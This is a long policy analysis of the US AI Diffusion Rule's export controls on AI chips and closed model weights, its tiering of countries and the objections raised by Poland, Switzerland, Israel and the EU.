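The chip count was probably the second-easiest claim to test, after the security certificate. Companies that shipped chips from one foreign country to another had to report every approved buyer and the quantity supplied. BIS could compare those reports with the buyer's inventory. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could prove that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

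The reporting requirements were carelessly drafted. One paragraph required companies to report the chips installed in their data centers *except* those in Tier 3 and in countries outside Tier 1. Read literally, this leaves out Tier 2, the only group of countries for which approved companies needed the status. BIS presumably meant to include Tier 2, and a second paragraph required companies to report their total computing power everywhere outside Tier 3, so the error might not have mattered much. The rule also set two timetables for half-yearly reports, with deadlines about two weeks apart.

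An inspector can count servers in an afternoon, but establishing what the chips were doing would have been much harder, because a training run and a busy commercial service can look alike from outside the machines. Complete logs would show the difference, but inspectors would have had to rely on the company to keep them.

The penalties gave companies a reason to be honest. BIS could revoke a company's status in one country or worldwide and refuse it further chips. That would have been a serious loss for a cloud company with data centers in a dozen countries, but a small operator with one site and one very profitable Chinese customer had less to lose.

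### The control on closed model weights

BIS required a license to send a closed model's weights, which its developer keeps private, to any country if training the model had taken 10^26 or more computational operations. That total included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data.

BIS chose the number of training operations as a "reasonable proxy" for what a model could do, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations for two reasons. Companies already stored the weights of models below the threshold all over the world, and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make it significantly easier to do things that threatened US security, such as designing weapons.

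If an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed, or roughly 400 trillion operations a second, 40,000 of them would take about ten weeks to perform 10^26 operations. A buyer using the small-order exception, with 1,700 H100s, would need nearly five years.

In early 2025, even the lowest ceiling for national status would have given a company enough chips to train a controlled model. BIS barred approved companies from training such models outside Tier 1, or for customers based outside it, unless they had permission. Because the ceiling was too high to prevent such training, BIS would have had to rely on its own audits and the company's promise to comply.

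**Foreign models.** BIS used a new foreign direct product rule to extend the control to models that had never been in the United States. The rule treated a model's weights as the product of the data center that trained it, so the weights fell under US law if the data center ran on controlled chips. A French company that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to a customer in India, even if it had finished the training on other hardware.

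BIS also warned cloud companies to be suspicious if a customer whose parent company was based outside Tier 1 wanted to train a model this large, even if the customer itself was in the United States. The weights could easily end up with the parent, and the cloud company might then be liable for helping to break the law.

**Published weights.** Anyone could publish weights without a license, however powerful the model. Oddly, this meant a company could post its best model online for the whole world, including China, but would need a license to send the same weights privately to a hospital in Warsaw. BIS exempted published weights because it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, because small companies and independent safety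 researchers depended on them, but it planned to keep monitoring the risks.

Users could also train published weights further without making them subject to the control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a moving threshold, whichever was higher.

**The moving threshold.** BIS excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks, because it saw no point in guarding a model weaker than one anybody could download. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold for closed models would rise from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. Developers could work out the threshold themselves or ask BIS to decide, with technical advice from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

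BIS described this in the preamble as an exemption for *less powerful* models, but the exemption depended on the number of operations used in training, which is an imperfect measure of capability. In the example above, a very efficient developer could have trained a closed model that beat every open one with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its weights would still have been exempt. A wasteful developer who used 4 × 10^26 operations on a mediocre model would have needed a license.

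### Who could receive the weights

A license was required unless the recipient was based in Tier 1, kept the weights outside Tier 3, and stored them in a facility that met the security conditions on buildings, networks and staff. The facility conditions applied even inside Tier 1, where BIS did not require the same security for chips.

BIS gave three accounts of how it would judge those applications. On one page of the preamble, it said it would presume denial for every application involving controlled weights, so that all of them would receive the same close scrutiny. On the next page, it said it would presume denial for destinations outside Tier 1 and approval for destinations inside it. The regulation itself, in section 742.6(b)(14), sets a presumption of denial for recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside Tier 1.

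Only the regulation is binding, so the company's headquarters would have mattered and the destination mostly would not. The first version in the preamble may be left over from an earlier draft, since it cites a paragraph of the regulations that the rule did not change. The table applies the regulation to some examples.

| Recipient | Where it would keep the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American company | Osaka | No license, if the facility is secure |
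| American company | Mumbai | No license, if the facility is secure |
| Indian company | Osaka | License required, presumption of denial |
| Indian company | Mumbai | License required, presumption of denial |
| Chinese company | Anywhere outside the US | License required, presumption of denial |
| American company | Shanghai | License required, no presumption stated |

The outcomes in the second and third rows depend on which text is applied. Under the preamble's second version, BIS would have presumed approval for the Indian company in Osaka, because Japan is in Tier 1. The regulation does not cover the case in the last row, though BIS would have been very unlikely to approve it.

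The rule was stricter about weights than about chips. An Indian cloud company could earn national status and install up to 320,000 H100-equivalents in Mumbai, but that status did not allow it to hold controlled model weights there. BIS allowed approved companies to keep such weights only in Tier 1 or in facilities that Tier 1 companies owned or operated. The Indian company's customers could still use the models over the internet, because BIS put no new restrictions on that.

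BIS was more lenient with individual employees. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export even inside the United States. BIS waived the new license requirement for permanent employees of Tier 1 companies, whatever their nationality. An Indian engineer with a permanent job at an American AI company could therefore have worked with model weights that no Indian company could expect to receive.

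### Whether 10^26 was the right threshold

Two years later, the threshold looks too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives data on how the company's models had improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

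Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of those models had advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). BIS wanted to guard models of this kind, but its control would not have covered them.

The comparison is fair because Anthropic seems to have counted the same things as BIS. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that the company's figures include the later stages of training, and quotes Anthropic's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

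The control might still have caught the very largest models, since "most" allows for exceptions, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN. Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's biggest models, had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that training methods had since become about three times as efficient. A new model of the same ability would then need about 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how quickly the training compute needed for a dangerous level of ability could fall below a fixed threshold.

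Kaplan's figures also come from a single company. Other developers generally keep theirs secret, and Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Less efficient companies may have needed more than 10^26 operations to train similar models, in which case the control would have applied to them but not to Anthropic.

The deeper problem is that the threshold could rise automatically but could fall only if BIS amended the rule. BIS had arranged for it to rise when open models improved, but had made no similar arrangement to lower it when training methods improved. BIS had also promised to consider other measures. But someone would first have had to notice that the threshold was out of date, and outsiders had been overestimating the size of Anthropic's training runs until the company corrected them.

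IT之家 reports that since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers. McCandlish also said that laws should consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. The lower threshold would suit a safety-reporting law for developers better than an export control. BIS had rejected a threshold below 10^26 because weaker models were already widespread, and a control at 10^25 would have covered many of them.

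More efficient training would also have weakened the ceilings that came with national status. BIS kept approved companies a year behind the leaders in cluster size, with roughly a third as many chips by its own figures. If training became three times as efficient, an approved company could match the leaders' previous generation of models without adding chips. The leaders would use the same methods and pull ahead again, so the gap might survive. But BIS also wanted the delay to give governments time to understand each generation of models before it spread, and more efficient training would have shortened that time.

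## The case for ranking countries by trust

BIS argued for the ranking mainly on the basis of where the biggest clusters of chips should be and who should oversee them. The White House made a similar argument more bluntly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the rule had support from both parties, including a letter from the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and a newspaper article by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Matt Pottinger, a former Trump security adviser. OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but put many more countries in the top one.

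### From large clusters to three tiers

BIS held that a hostile country could not train a leading AI model without thousands of advanced chips, even if it had all the code it wanted. Chips are physical objects that few companies make, so a government can control them more easily than ideas. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy research organization RAND, explained the rule more than he campaigned for it. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), he described computing power as a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads around the world.

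Supporters also thought large clusters were starting to move abroad, though this was still mostly a forecast. On *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast about the rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of this was probably still planned, since Malaysia had only 0.1 gigawatts in 2023, according to a CSIS report. According to the same report, more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was in the United States and more than three quarters was in Tier 1. Heim told ChinaTalk that officials had surely checked such numbers before choosing the percentage limits for approved companies, and that they wanted to preserve this distribution.

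BIS also assumed that chips and model weights can be stolen or diverted even from an approved company in an allied country. It worried most about weights, because a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and keep using the model forever.

If the risk exists everywhere, the government needs to know where the chips are. BIS said a worldwide license requirement would show it where they were, who used them and for what. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, told ChinaTalk that checking data centers without such a baseline was like looking for a needle in a haystack. He cited reports that Nvidia had inspected some data centers once and the owners had then shipped the chips elsewhere. In 2023, BIS had asked the industry about building controls into the chips, but companies showed little enthusiasm. Goodrich thought a global licensing scheme was the only option left.

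BIS wanted the power to refuse a sale or attach conditions to it before the chips shipped, and a license requirement allows both. Requiring sellers to report every large shipment could have shown BIS where chips were going without ranking countries or refusing anyone, but a report sent after the chips had left would have come too late to stop them.

A worldwide license requirement would catch many harmless sales, and the tiers were meant to fix this. The Export Control Reform Act directs BIS to focus on technologies that pose a serious threat, so BIS gave low-risk countries and small orders an easier path. For larger orders in Tier 2, the quotas gave companies a reason to improve their security and earn approved status. CSIS saw the quotas as an admission that the United States could not police every data center. By reducing the number of surplus chips in circulation, the quotas would limit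 how many could end up in China.

### Three aims in one ranking

Supporters wanted the ranking to stop the diversion of chips, to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and close partner countries, and to get other countries to adopt American security standards. These aims often support the same policies, but they are separate. A comment to BIS from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a think tank, listed stopping chip smuggling and preserving the American lead in computing power as different objectives.

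The White House was open about the second aim. It said the United States must not "offshore this critical technology" and praised universal approved status for "keeping frontier training at home". BIS was more cautious. It said in the rule's preamble that large clusters should be in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse, but that American developers might need to build some of them abroad to keep their lead.

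Anthropic made the longest argument about offshoring in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It pointed out that the US share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and that Chinese firms had come to dominate solar panels and batteries, both first developed in America. Anthropic expected AI data centers to move abroad too, because some foreign governments were offering huge sums and plenty of power. It also thought chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to supply both American and foreign projects in the near term, so a cluster built abroad would take the place of one at home.

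The scarcity argument is the stronger of the two, but it works only if American sites can use the chips. Patel told ChinaTalk that the West would not have had data centers for many of the chips bound for other countries. The Carnegie Endowment thought the rule made sense only if the United States also made it easier to build power plants and data centers. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in export limits, since it needs large amounts of computing power and the limits might leave more for American AI companies.

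Much of Anthropic's submission defended controls on China, which predated the Diffusion Rule and did not depend on it. For example, Anthropic estimated that by 2027 countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times higher than countries with the latest ones. If so, that is a good reason to keep advanced chips out of China, but it doesn't help decide whether Portugal belongs in Tier 1.

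The third aim, which grew out of a deal with the Emirati technology company G42, was to get more countries and companies to choose American technology over Chinese. After the United States began requiring licenses for chips going to the UAE in 2023, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In return it got access to Nvidia chips. The White House spoke of making the world's AI run "on American rails". American leverage depended on China having few advanced chips to export, which officials believed was true in early 2025.

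BIS did not sort its provisions by aim, so the table below involves some judgment.

| Provision | Stopping diversion | Keeping frontier training in Tier 1 | Spreading US standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement | Yes | No | No |
| Country allocation | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, as an incentive |
| Extra chips for government assurances | Yes | No | Yes |
| Security conditions for approved companies | Yes | No | Yes |
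| Rising ceilings for national status | Partly | Yes | No |
| 25% and 7% limits for universal status | Partly | Yes | No |
| 50% limit for US companies | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on training controlled models outside Tier 1 | Partly | Yes | No |

The percentage limits show most clearly that the second aim was separate. Even an American cloud company with perfect security that had never lost a chip could put no more than 7% of its computing power in any one Tier 2 country.

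A country could also do badly on the second aim while posing little risk of diversion. For example, a neutral country with excellent customs officers and no Chinese-owned data centers might still refuse to let American companies use a cluster there for military work during a war, or might take over the chips. That was a reason to keep the largest clusters elsewhere, even though the country would belong with Japan if only diversion mattered.

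Tier 2 seems to have contained several countries of this kind. CSIS attributed India's place to its history of nonalignment and pointed out that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were outside Western intelligence-sharing arrangements. It thought some countries in Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe were there because of diversion. If these outside guesses are right, better export enforcement would have addressed the concern about the diversion countries but done much less for the others. A government can hire more customs inspectors fairly quickly, but it is unlikely to give up a decades-old foreign policy for a larger chip quota.

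### Why supporters preferred published tiers

The G42 deal took months to negotiate, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that the process frustrated most of those involved. Officials liked the result but didn't think they could repeat the process for every country and company. They wanted standard terms that a company could meet once and then rely on.

Congress had also told BIS to make its rules "transparent, predictable, and timely". BIS said it had published quotas and ceilings through 2027 to give buyers and the industry that predictability. A data center takes years to plan and build, so a company wants to know early whether it will be able to get the chips to fill it.

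The rule offered some buyers more certainty than others, though nobody knew what would happen after 2027. A company with national status would have known its own ceiling for each quarter, while one that relied on the country allocation would have known the country's total but not how much its rivals would take before it applied.

Supporters also thought the tiers would help BIS make better use of a small staff. Heim told ChinaTalk that the rule's designers knew they were short of money and had problems with licensing, so they wanted to focus on the biggest shipments. Before the rule, Microsoft needed a license for each shipment to the UAE, but with universal status it could have built there and in other Tier 2 countries under a single approval. Heim thought the total number of licenses might fall.

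The rule might also have increased BIS's workload. Larger buyers in Poland, India and Brazil, which had needed no licenses before, would have had to apply for them. BIS would also have had to vet approved companies and inspect their sites and records. CSIS noted, however, that the exception for small orders would help buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had needed a license for any advanced chip. Goodrich, who was broadly sympathetic to the rule, told ChinaTalk it was still an open question whether the Commerce Department could run a program this big.

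Published tiers may also reduce favoritism. Supporters put more emphasis on speed and predictability, but their argument also implies this benefit. If officials negotiate each sale separately, a buyer with friends in Washington or a large investment to offer might get better terms. Under a published quota, a well-connected company and an unknown one in the same country face the same limit.

The Diffusion Rule would have only partly limited governments' ability to lobby for special treatment. BIS could add a country to Tier 1 without applying any published standard, and governments could negotiate over the assurances that could double their quotas. But they would have found it harder to bargain over individual shipments, which was probably most of the benefit.

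### The changes supporters proposed

Anthropic wanted to keep the rule in force while the new administration revised it. It warned that Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips ahead of the May 2025 compliance date and that a pause would give them more time.

It recommended letting Tier 2 countries with strong data center security and technology controls move up or receive more chips, possibly through agreements with Washington. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have needed such an agreement before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The agreement would have required their governments to align their export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

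This was stricter than the rule in one respect, because the rule would have let a large American company with universal status put more than 50,000 chips in a Tier 2 country without any promise from the host government.

Anthropic also wanted to lower the limit for small orders because, as it warned in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), people could make several purchases just below it. The limit applied to a whole corporate group, so a smuggler would have needed several shell companies with a hidden common owner. Anthropic said Chinese firms were setting up such companies quickly, so the worry was reasonable. With a lower limit, smugglers would have needed more shell companies to get the same number of chips, but universities and hospitals would also have had to file more license applications. Anthropic didn't suggest a figure, leaving that to the government's End-User Review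 Committee. It also asked for more money for BIS to enforce the controls.

OpenAI (2025) proposed a bigger change in a March letter to the White House science office about the administration's planned AI strategy. The proposal kept three tiers but reserved Tier 2 for countries with a history of failing to stop the diversion of chips and other American technology. Tier 1 would include American allies and other countries that used AI according to democratic principles and had a relatively low risk of diversion. Tier 1 countries would have no national quotas, though OpenAI suggested that their data centers might have to avoid Huawei chips and other Chinese equipment.

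OpenAI also asked for a transparent process for moving from Tier 2 to Tier 1, with American help for governments that needed better security. In the meantime, a buyer in Tier 2 could get advanced chips if it met Tier 1 security requirements and added protections against diversion.

OpenAI's definition of Tier 2 would have answered one of the main complaints about BIS's list, because it would have put countries there for something they had done. Poland would presumably have moved up to Tier 1. But some countries fit neither tier. An authoritarian government with no record of diversion would fail OpenAI's democratic test for Tier 1 without meeting its definition of Tier 2. A country's record is also an imperfect guide to future diversion, since smugglers have good reason to move to countries where they haven't been caught.

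After the administration promised a replacement rule, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested judging allies partly by their conduct. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended strict import limits for any country, including an ally, that did not uphold American export controls. It also recommended technology that verifies a chip's location, which would let BIS check on the chips directly and rely less on a country's reputation.

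The second aim also still had support after the rule ended. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to make sure the replacement encouraged companies to keep most of their computing infrastructure for frontier training in the United States.

### From risky buyers to graded countries

The case is weakest where it moves from judging buyers to judging countries. Companies and individuals divert chips, but BIS graded the countries where they were based. CSIS pointed out that Tier 2 put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. Even within one country, an established bank has little in common with a trading company registered last month.

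It is still reasonable to consider a buyer's country, because its government runs the customs service, decides whether to prosecute smugglers and can help or obstruct American inspectors. Smugglers can also replace a shell company in days, so one buyer's clean record may mean little. BIS might know a lot about how Malaysia enforces its export laws but nothing about a new Malaysian company.

A country's grade is much more useful for deciding where to inspect than for deciding whom to restrict. Suppose 2% of buyers divert chips in one country and 10% do in another. An agency with few inspectors should send more of them to the second country. But 90% of buyers there don't divert chips, and a national quota restricts them too. Meanwhile, smugglers in the first country benefit from lighter checks.

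Supporters could reply that approved status corrected for this. BIS offered far more chips to Tier 2 companies that accepted "concrete, verifiable, and robust security measures", so these companies could largely avoid the limits set by their country's tier. Heim told ChinaTalk that approved status would also give BIS a continuing relationship with the company, which would have to check that its own customers weren't passing computing power on to China. That is better than checking a buyer only at the time of sale, because the wrong people can use a chip remotely without moving it.

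The reply is a good one for large, well-run companies, but smaller ones might have struggled with the cost of applying and meeting the conditions. Goodrich expected many Tier 2 applicants to fail and many others to succeed, and questioned whether a small Nepalese cloud company that couldn't get through the process should be building an AI data center. That is a fair question about a company that wants tens of thousands of chips. Nobody learned how many applicants would have passed, because the rule never operated.

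Approval might also have depended on more than the company, because the rule's wording about arrangements between governments was unclear. CSIS understood applicants to be "strongly encouraged" to get government assurances first. If BIS had required those assurances, the problem that approved status was supposed to solve would have returned.

Even a successful Tier 2 company would have had a limit on its chips, which it could not have raised by improving its security.

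## The objections of allies placed in the second tier

The European Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day BIS released the Diffusion Rule. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the two commissioners responsible for technology and trade said they were concerned about the limits on some EU members and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already complained to the Biden administration and hoped to find a solution with its successor.

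Over the next four months, the governments of Poland, Switzerland and Israel also tried to change their rank. The excluded partners and their supporters complained mainly that Washington had given no reasons, ignored their security ties with the United States, divided the EU's single market, and made long-term planning harder. BIS could have dealt with some of these complaints without moving anyone to Tier 1, for example by publishing its reasons for each country's rank. But it could hardly have ended the division of the single market without giving all 27 EU members the same rank.

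### No reasons and no warning

The Polish government did not expect to be placed in the second tier. The digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the United States had not informed Poland of the decision, according to the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). He called the decision "incomprehensible" and asked the foreign minister to act. The Polish embassy in Washington asked for the rationale, and a deputy foreign minister discussed the issue with the American ambassador. The Americans promised political and technical consultations.

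Those consultations apparently produced no explanation before President Biden left office. In March, Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said the outgoing administration "was unable to provide us with a specific reason" for the country's place in Tier 2, according to Barbara Erling of Reuters. This is only the Polish account of the talks, but it is consistent with BIS having published no reasons for any country's placement.

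In Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*, Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, also questioned the categories, calling them "difficult to understand" and asking whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow down development in Switzerland. Switzerland could address a security concern, for example by hiring more export inspectors, but that would not help if Washington wanted to hold back Swiss industry.

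Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, found the choice of European countries "baffling" but suggested that some might have been left out of the first tier because they were less advanced in AI. She called that reasoning short-sighted, since a country like Portugal might not want large data centers now but could in five years (Davies, 2025, *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*).

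*Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported a different theory, that Israel, Switzerland and the excluded EU countries all lacked laws to stop technology leaking to China and Russia. A government that believed Hmaidi's explanation might spend more on AI, while one that believed the theory in Globes might pass an export law. Without an answer from Washington, either government could easily spend years fixing the wrong problem.

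BIS may have had good reasons to keep quiet. Its evidence could have come from intelligence sources, and publicly criticizing an ally's customs service might have caused more offense than saying nothing. But neither reason explains why officials couldn't have given the Polish government at least a general answer in private.

### Whether an alliance should count

Polish leaders took the ranking as a judgment on Poland's loyalty. Gawkowski said the Americans did not understand that they had a loyal ally. President Andrzej Duda said the United States had placed Poland among the countries it did not consider the most trusted. Jarosław Królewski, the founder of an AI start-up, said Poland's classification was possibly "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II". *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025), an article by Ian Murphy and Marceli Hązła in Small Wars Journal, collects these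 and other Polish reactions.

Three industry associations made the case more politely in a letter to the American embassy on 27 January. They pointed out in the Polish Information Technology Society's *A letter from the Polish ICT industry* that Poland was on NATO's eastern border, had bought large quantities of American weapons and had joined the missions in Iraq and Afghanistan. They said the decision had seriously damaged Poles' belief that they were close allies of the United States, and asked the new administration to move Poland to the top tier.

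Murphy and Hązła also argued that the sale of 32 F-35 fighter jets to Poland showed how much the United States trusted it with sensitive technology. Uri Eliabayev, an Israeli AI consultant, made the same comparison at a parliamentary hearing on 15 January. According to the minutes, the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 9* (2025), he said Israel was good enough to buy F-35s but apparently not good enough to buy a few GPUs, the processors used for AI.

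The comparison is only partly convincing. An air force keeps its F-35s on guarded bases, while AI chips can be rented over the internet. Private companies would have bought many of the chips, and a government that protects its own weapons well may know little about what those companies do.

But measures to prevent diversion were only one of BIS's two criteria for the ranking. The other was the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies, and on that criterion Poland had a stronger claim than neutral Ireland, which was in Tier 1. Poland could also make a case on preventing diversion. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Pablo Chavez and Matthew Eitel argued that Poland and the Baltic states belonged to important export control arrangements and had committed to preventing the diversion of technology. They wanted Washington to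 state any real security concerns publicly and to agree with these countries on the steps they would need to take to reach Tier 1.

Membership and commitments don't prove that a country enforces its controls well, but BIS never said that Poland's enforcement was inadequate.

Murphy and Hązła blamed the damage mainly on poor communication and thought the tiers themselves had some logic. Advance notice would have spared Polish ministers the surprise but probably wouldn't have satisfied them, because they objected mainly to being in Tier 2.

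### A border inside the single market

Goods can move between EU countries without customs checks. Davies gives the example of a buyer who orders chips in Germany, a Tier 1 country, and wants to take them to Austria, which was in Tier 2. This is an ordinary movement of goods within one market under EU law, but it is a reexport under American law, and the Diffusion Rule required a license for it unless an exception applied.

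The headquarters test made the problem worse, because it also divided companies operating in the same country. An Austrian company's data center in Munich would have faced limits that a German company's data center next door would not, although the single market is supposed to spare companies from planning around internal borders.

BIS would have had trouble enforcing different tiers within the EU. There are no customs checks between Germany and Austria, so it would have had to rely on certificates and company records. Davies notes that some EU countries have export controls of their own that don't always exist at the EU level, which gave BIS some reason to judge them separately. But if BIS didn't trust Austria's controls, putting Germany in a higher tier gave less protection than it seemed to, because a dishonest buyer could drive chips from Germany across the border.

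The division also affected supercomputers that EU countries were buying jointly. According to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025), the EU's joint supercomputing program had commissioned nine machines, five of them in the Tier 2 countries of Luxembourg, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal. It planned three more in Greece, Poland and Hungary. Greece and Luxembourg were also due to host two of the first "AI factories", which would give AI developers access to supercomputers.

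Supercomputers that already had their chips could have kept running but would eventually have needed new ones. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, said an AI factory built then would be outdated within three years. Hoos, who is German, saw no reason to exempt Germany but not Luxembourg, and accused the United States of undermining the idea behind the European Union.

The European Parliament debated the rule on 11 February. Its briefing for the debate, *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), lists the 17 EU countries outside Tier 1: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. In a formal question to the Commission, members of the Parliament said the tiers threatened the functioning of the single market and the EU's common approach to AI.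 The Parliament did not plan to vote on a resolution, so the debate could not produce a formal position.

Meanwhile, the Commission was seeking a joint response from member states. Bertuzzi and Pandiello (2025), in *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips*, report that it was collecting written comments and wanted to hear about any bilateral talks with Washington. It had good reason to ask about such talks, because a separate deal moving Poland to Tier 1 would help Poland but leave the market divided and the countries still in Tier 2 without a powerful supporter.

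In a submission to BIS on 12 May, the European trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) made the same complaint about the unequal treatment of EU members and NATO allies, and asked the new administration to abandon the approach. BIS announced the next day that it would not enforce the rule.

### Planning past 2027

Standerski said the limit would not halt Polish AI development in 2025 or 2026. But a public computing project takes several years to plan and buy, while the country tiers were fixed only until 2027 and a new administration could change them completely. In CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025), Standerski described American decisions on chips as arbitrary and often detached from established trade rules.

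Swiss researchers had similar worries. Marcel Salathé, who helps run the AI center at the technical university EPFL in Lausanne, told Swissinfo that his colleagues were already thinking about how many chips they might need over the next five years. They could not plan properly without knowing whether they would receive what they ordered. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre had enough chips for the time being, but its associate director, Maria Grazia Giuffreda, was concerned about getting chips for a possible upgrade between 2028 and 2032.

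Supporters of the rule had argued that publishing limits through 2027 would make planning easier. That was true for a company that wanted to fill a data center in 2026, but not for Giuffreda, because BIS had set no allocation for the years in question.

Standerski was right about the new administration, which dropped the limits within four months. But the reversal also shows that the complaint went beyond the Diffusion Rule, because Washington can change the terms for any country that depends on American chips, with or without published tiers. Buyers were still uncertain after May 2025, since BIS had promised a replacement but had not said what it would contain.

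### How much Poland stood to lose

Standerski estimated that Poland would use less than 10% of its limit in 2025. This estimate needs some care because CIJ Europe describes 50,000 chips as an annual limit, whereas BIS set that limit for three years combined. Even so, Poland had plenty of room. If it had bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 and doubled its purchases in each of the next two years, it would have reached 35,000 by the end of 2027. Orders under the small-order exception would not have counted toward the limit.

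The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) also expected only minor effects in the short term in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025). It estimated that Poland already had about 5,000 advanced GPUs, mainly in universities and research centers. The industry associations conceded in their letter that the limit did not affect any specific AI project at the time.

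Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, was the most relaxed. After the US dropped the restrictions, he called the dispute "a storm in a teacup" and said Poland's quota had been five times what it needed. He explained the government's annoyance by saying that "there were some categories and groups", according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*.

Poland's early complaint was much more about status than about chips. In January, the country's public broadcaster, Polish Radio, reported in *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier'* (2025) that Poland was now in the same group as Mongolia and Nigeria. A larger chip allocation would not have resolved this complaint, but a place in Tier 1 would have, even if Poland had never bought another chip.

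The same numbers that make Poland's complaint look trivial also weaken the case for limiting Poland, because a limit that a country doesn't reach stops very little diversion. The limit might have been useful later if smugglers had moved to Poland or a foreign company had suddenly ordered 60,000 chips for a site near Warsaw. Those things might never have happened, and BIS could have guarded against them by requiring licenses for large orders everywhere and looking closely at unusual ones. It didn't need to publicly rank Poland below Spain, which immediately damaged US relations with an ally.

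PISM also expected the rule to discourage large technology companies from building data centers in Tier 2 countries such as Poland, because BIS capped how much of their computing power they could place there. A cloud company choosing between Berlin and Warsaw would have faced this cap only in Warsaw. According to Chavez and Eitel, companies such as Microsoft and Google had already invested billions in Polish data centers and research. A few canceled projects could have hurt Poland more than the allocation, but BIS dropped the rule before anyone could see whether companies would change their plans.

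PISM also doubted that, in the longer term, Polish companies could build leading AI models with 50,000 advanced GPUs. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw quoted by Notes from Poland (2025), concluded that Tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". His conclusion was close to BIS's intention, which was to keep the training of the most advanced models in Tier 1. But Poland had no project of that size, so for the time being the rule limited its ambitions more than its computing power.

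### Switzerland's estimates and its lobbyists

The Swiss feared a more immediate shortage. According to Swissinfo, the science policy group CH++ estimated that Switzerland could receive about 16,500 of the latest AI chips from 2025 to 2027, and that the country's 20 largest companies could easily use 60% of them. The full allocation would be only about one and a half times the 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips already in Switzerland's Alps supercomputer.

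That comparison mixes two generations of chips. The AI processor in a Grace Hopper belongs to the same generation as the H100, but CH++ counted newer, faster chips. At the H100's rating of 15,800 TPP, Alps comes to about 170 million TPP, or just over a fifth of Switzerland's allocation of 790 million. Alps would not have counted against that allocation, so Switzerland could have built four more machines of that size.

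The estimate for the 20 companies is also less alarming. Sixty percent of the allocation is 474 million TPP, or an average of 23.7 million for each company over three years. Under the small-order exception, each could have bought 26.9 million TPP in a single year without using any of the allocation. Demand would have been uneven, and a large drug company might have needed much more than a bank, but most of these purchases could probably have gone ahead without a license.

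Like Poland, Switzerland mostly responded by lobbying. Swissinfo's newsletter *Switzerland Today* reported on 27 January that Minister Parmelin was already in contact with the Americans and planned to try to overturn the decision. He argued that the federal technology institutes used the chips to produce innovations that mattered to the United States, so restricting them would be an "own goal".

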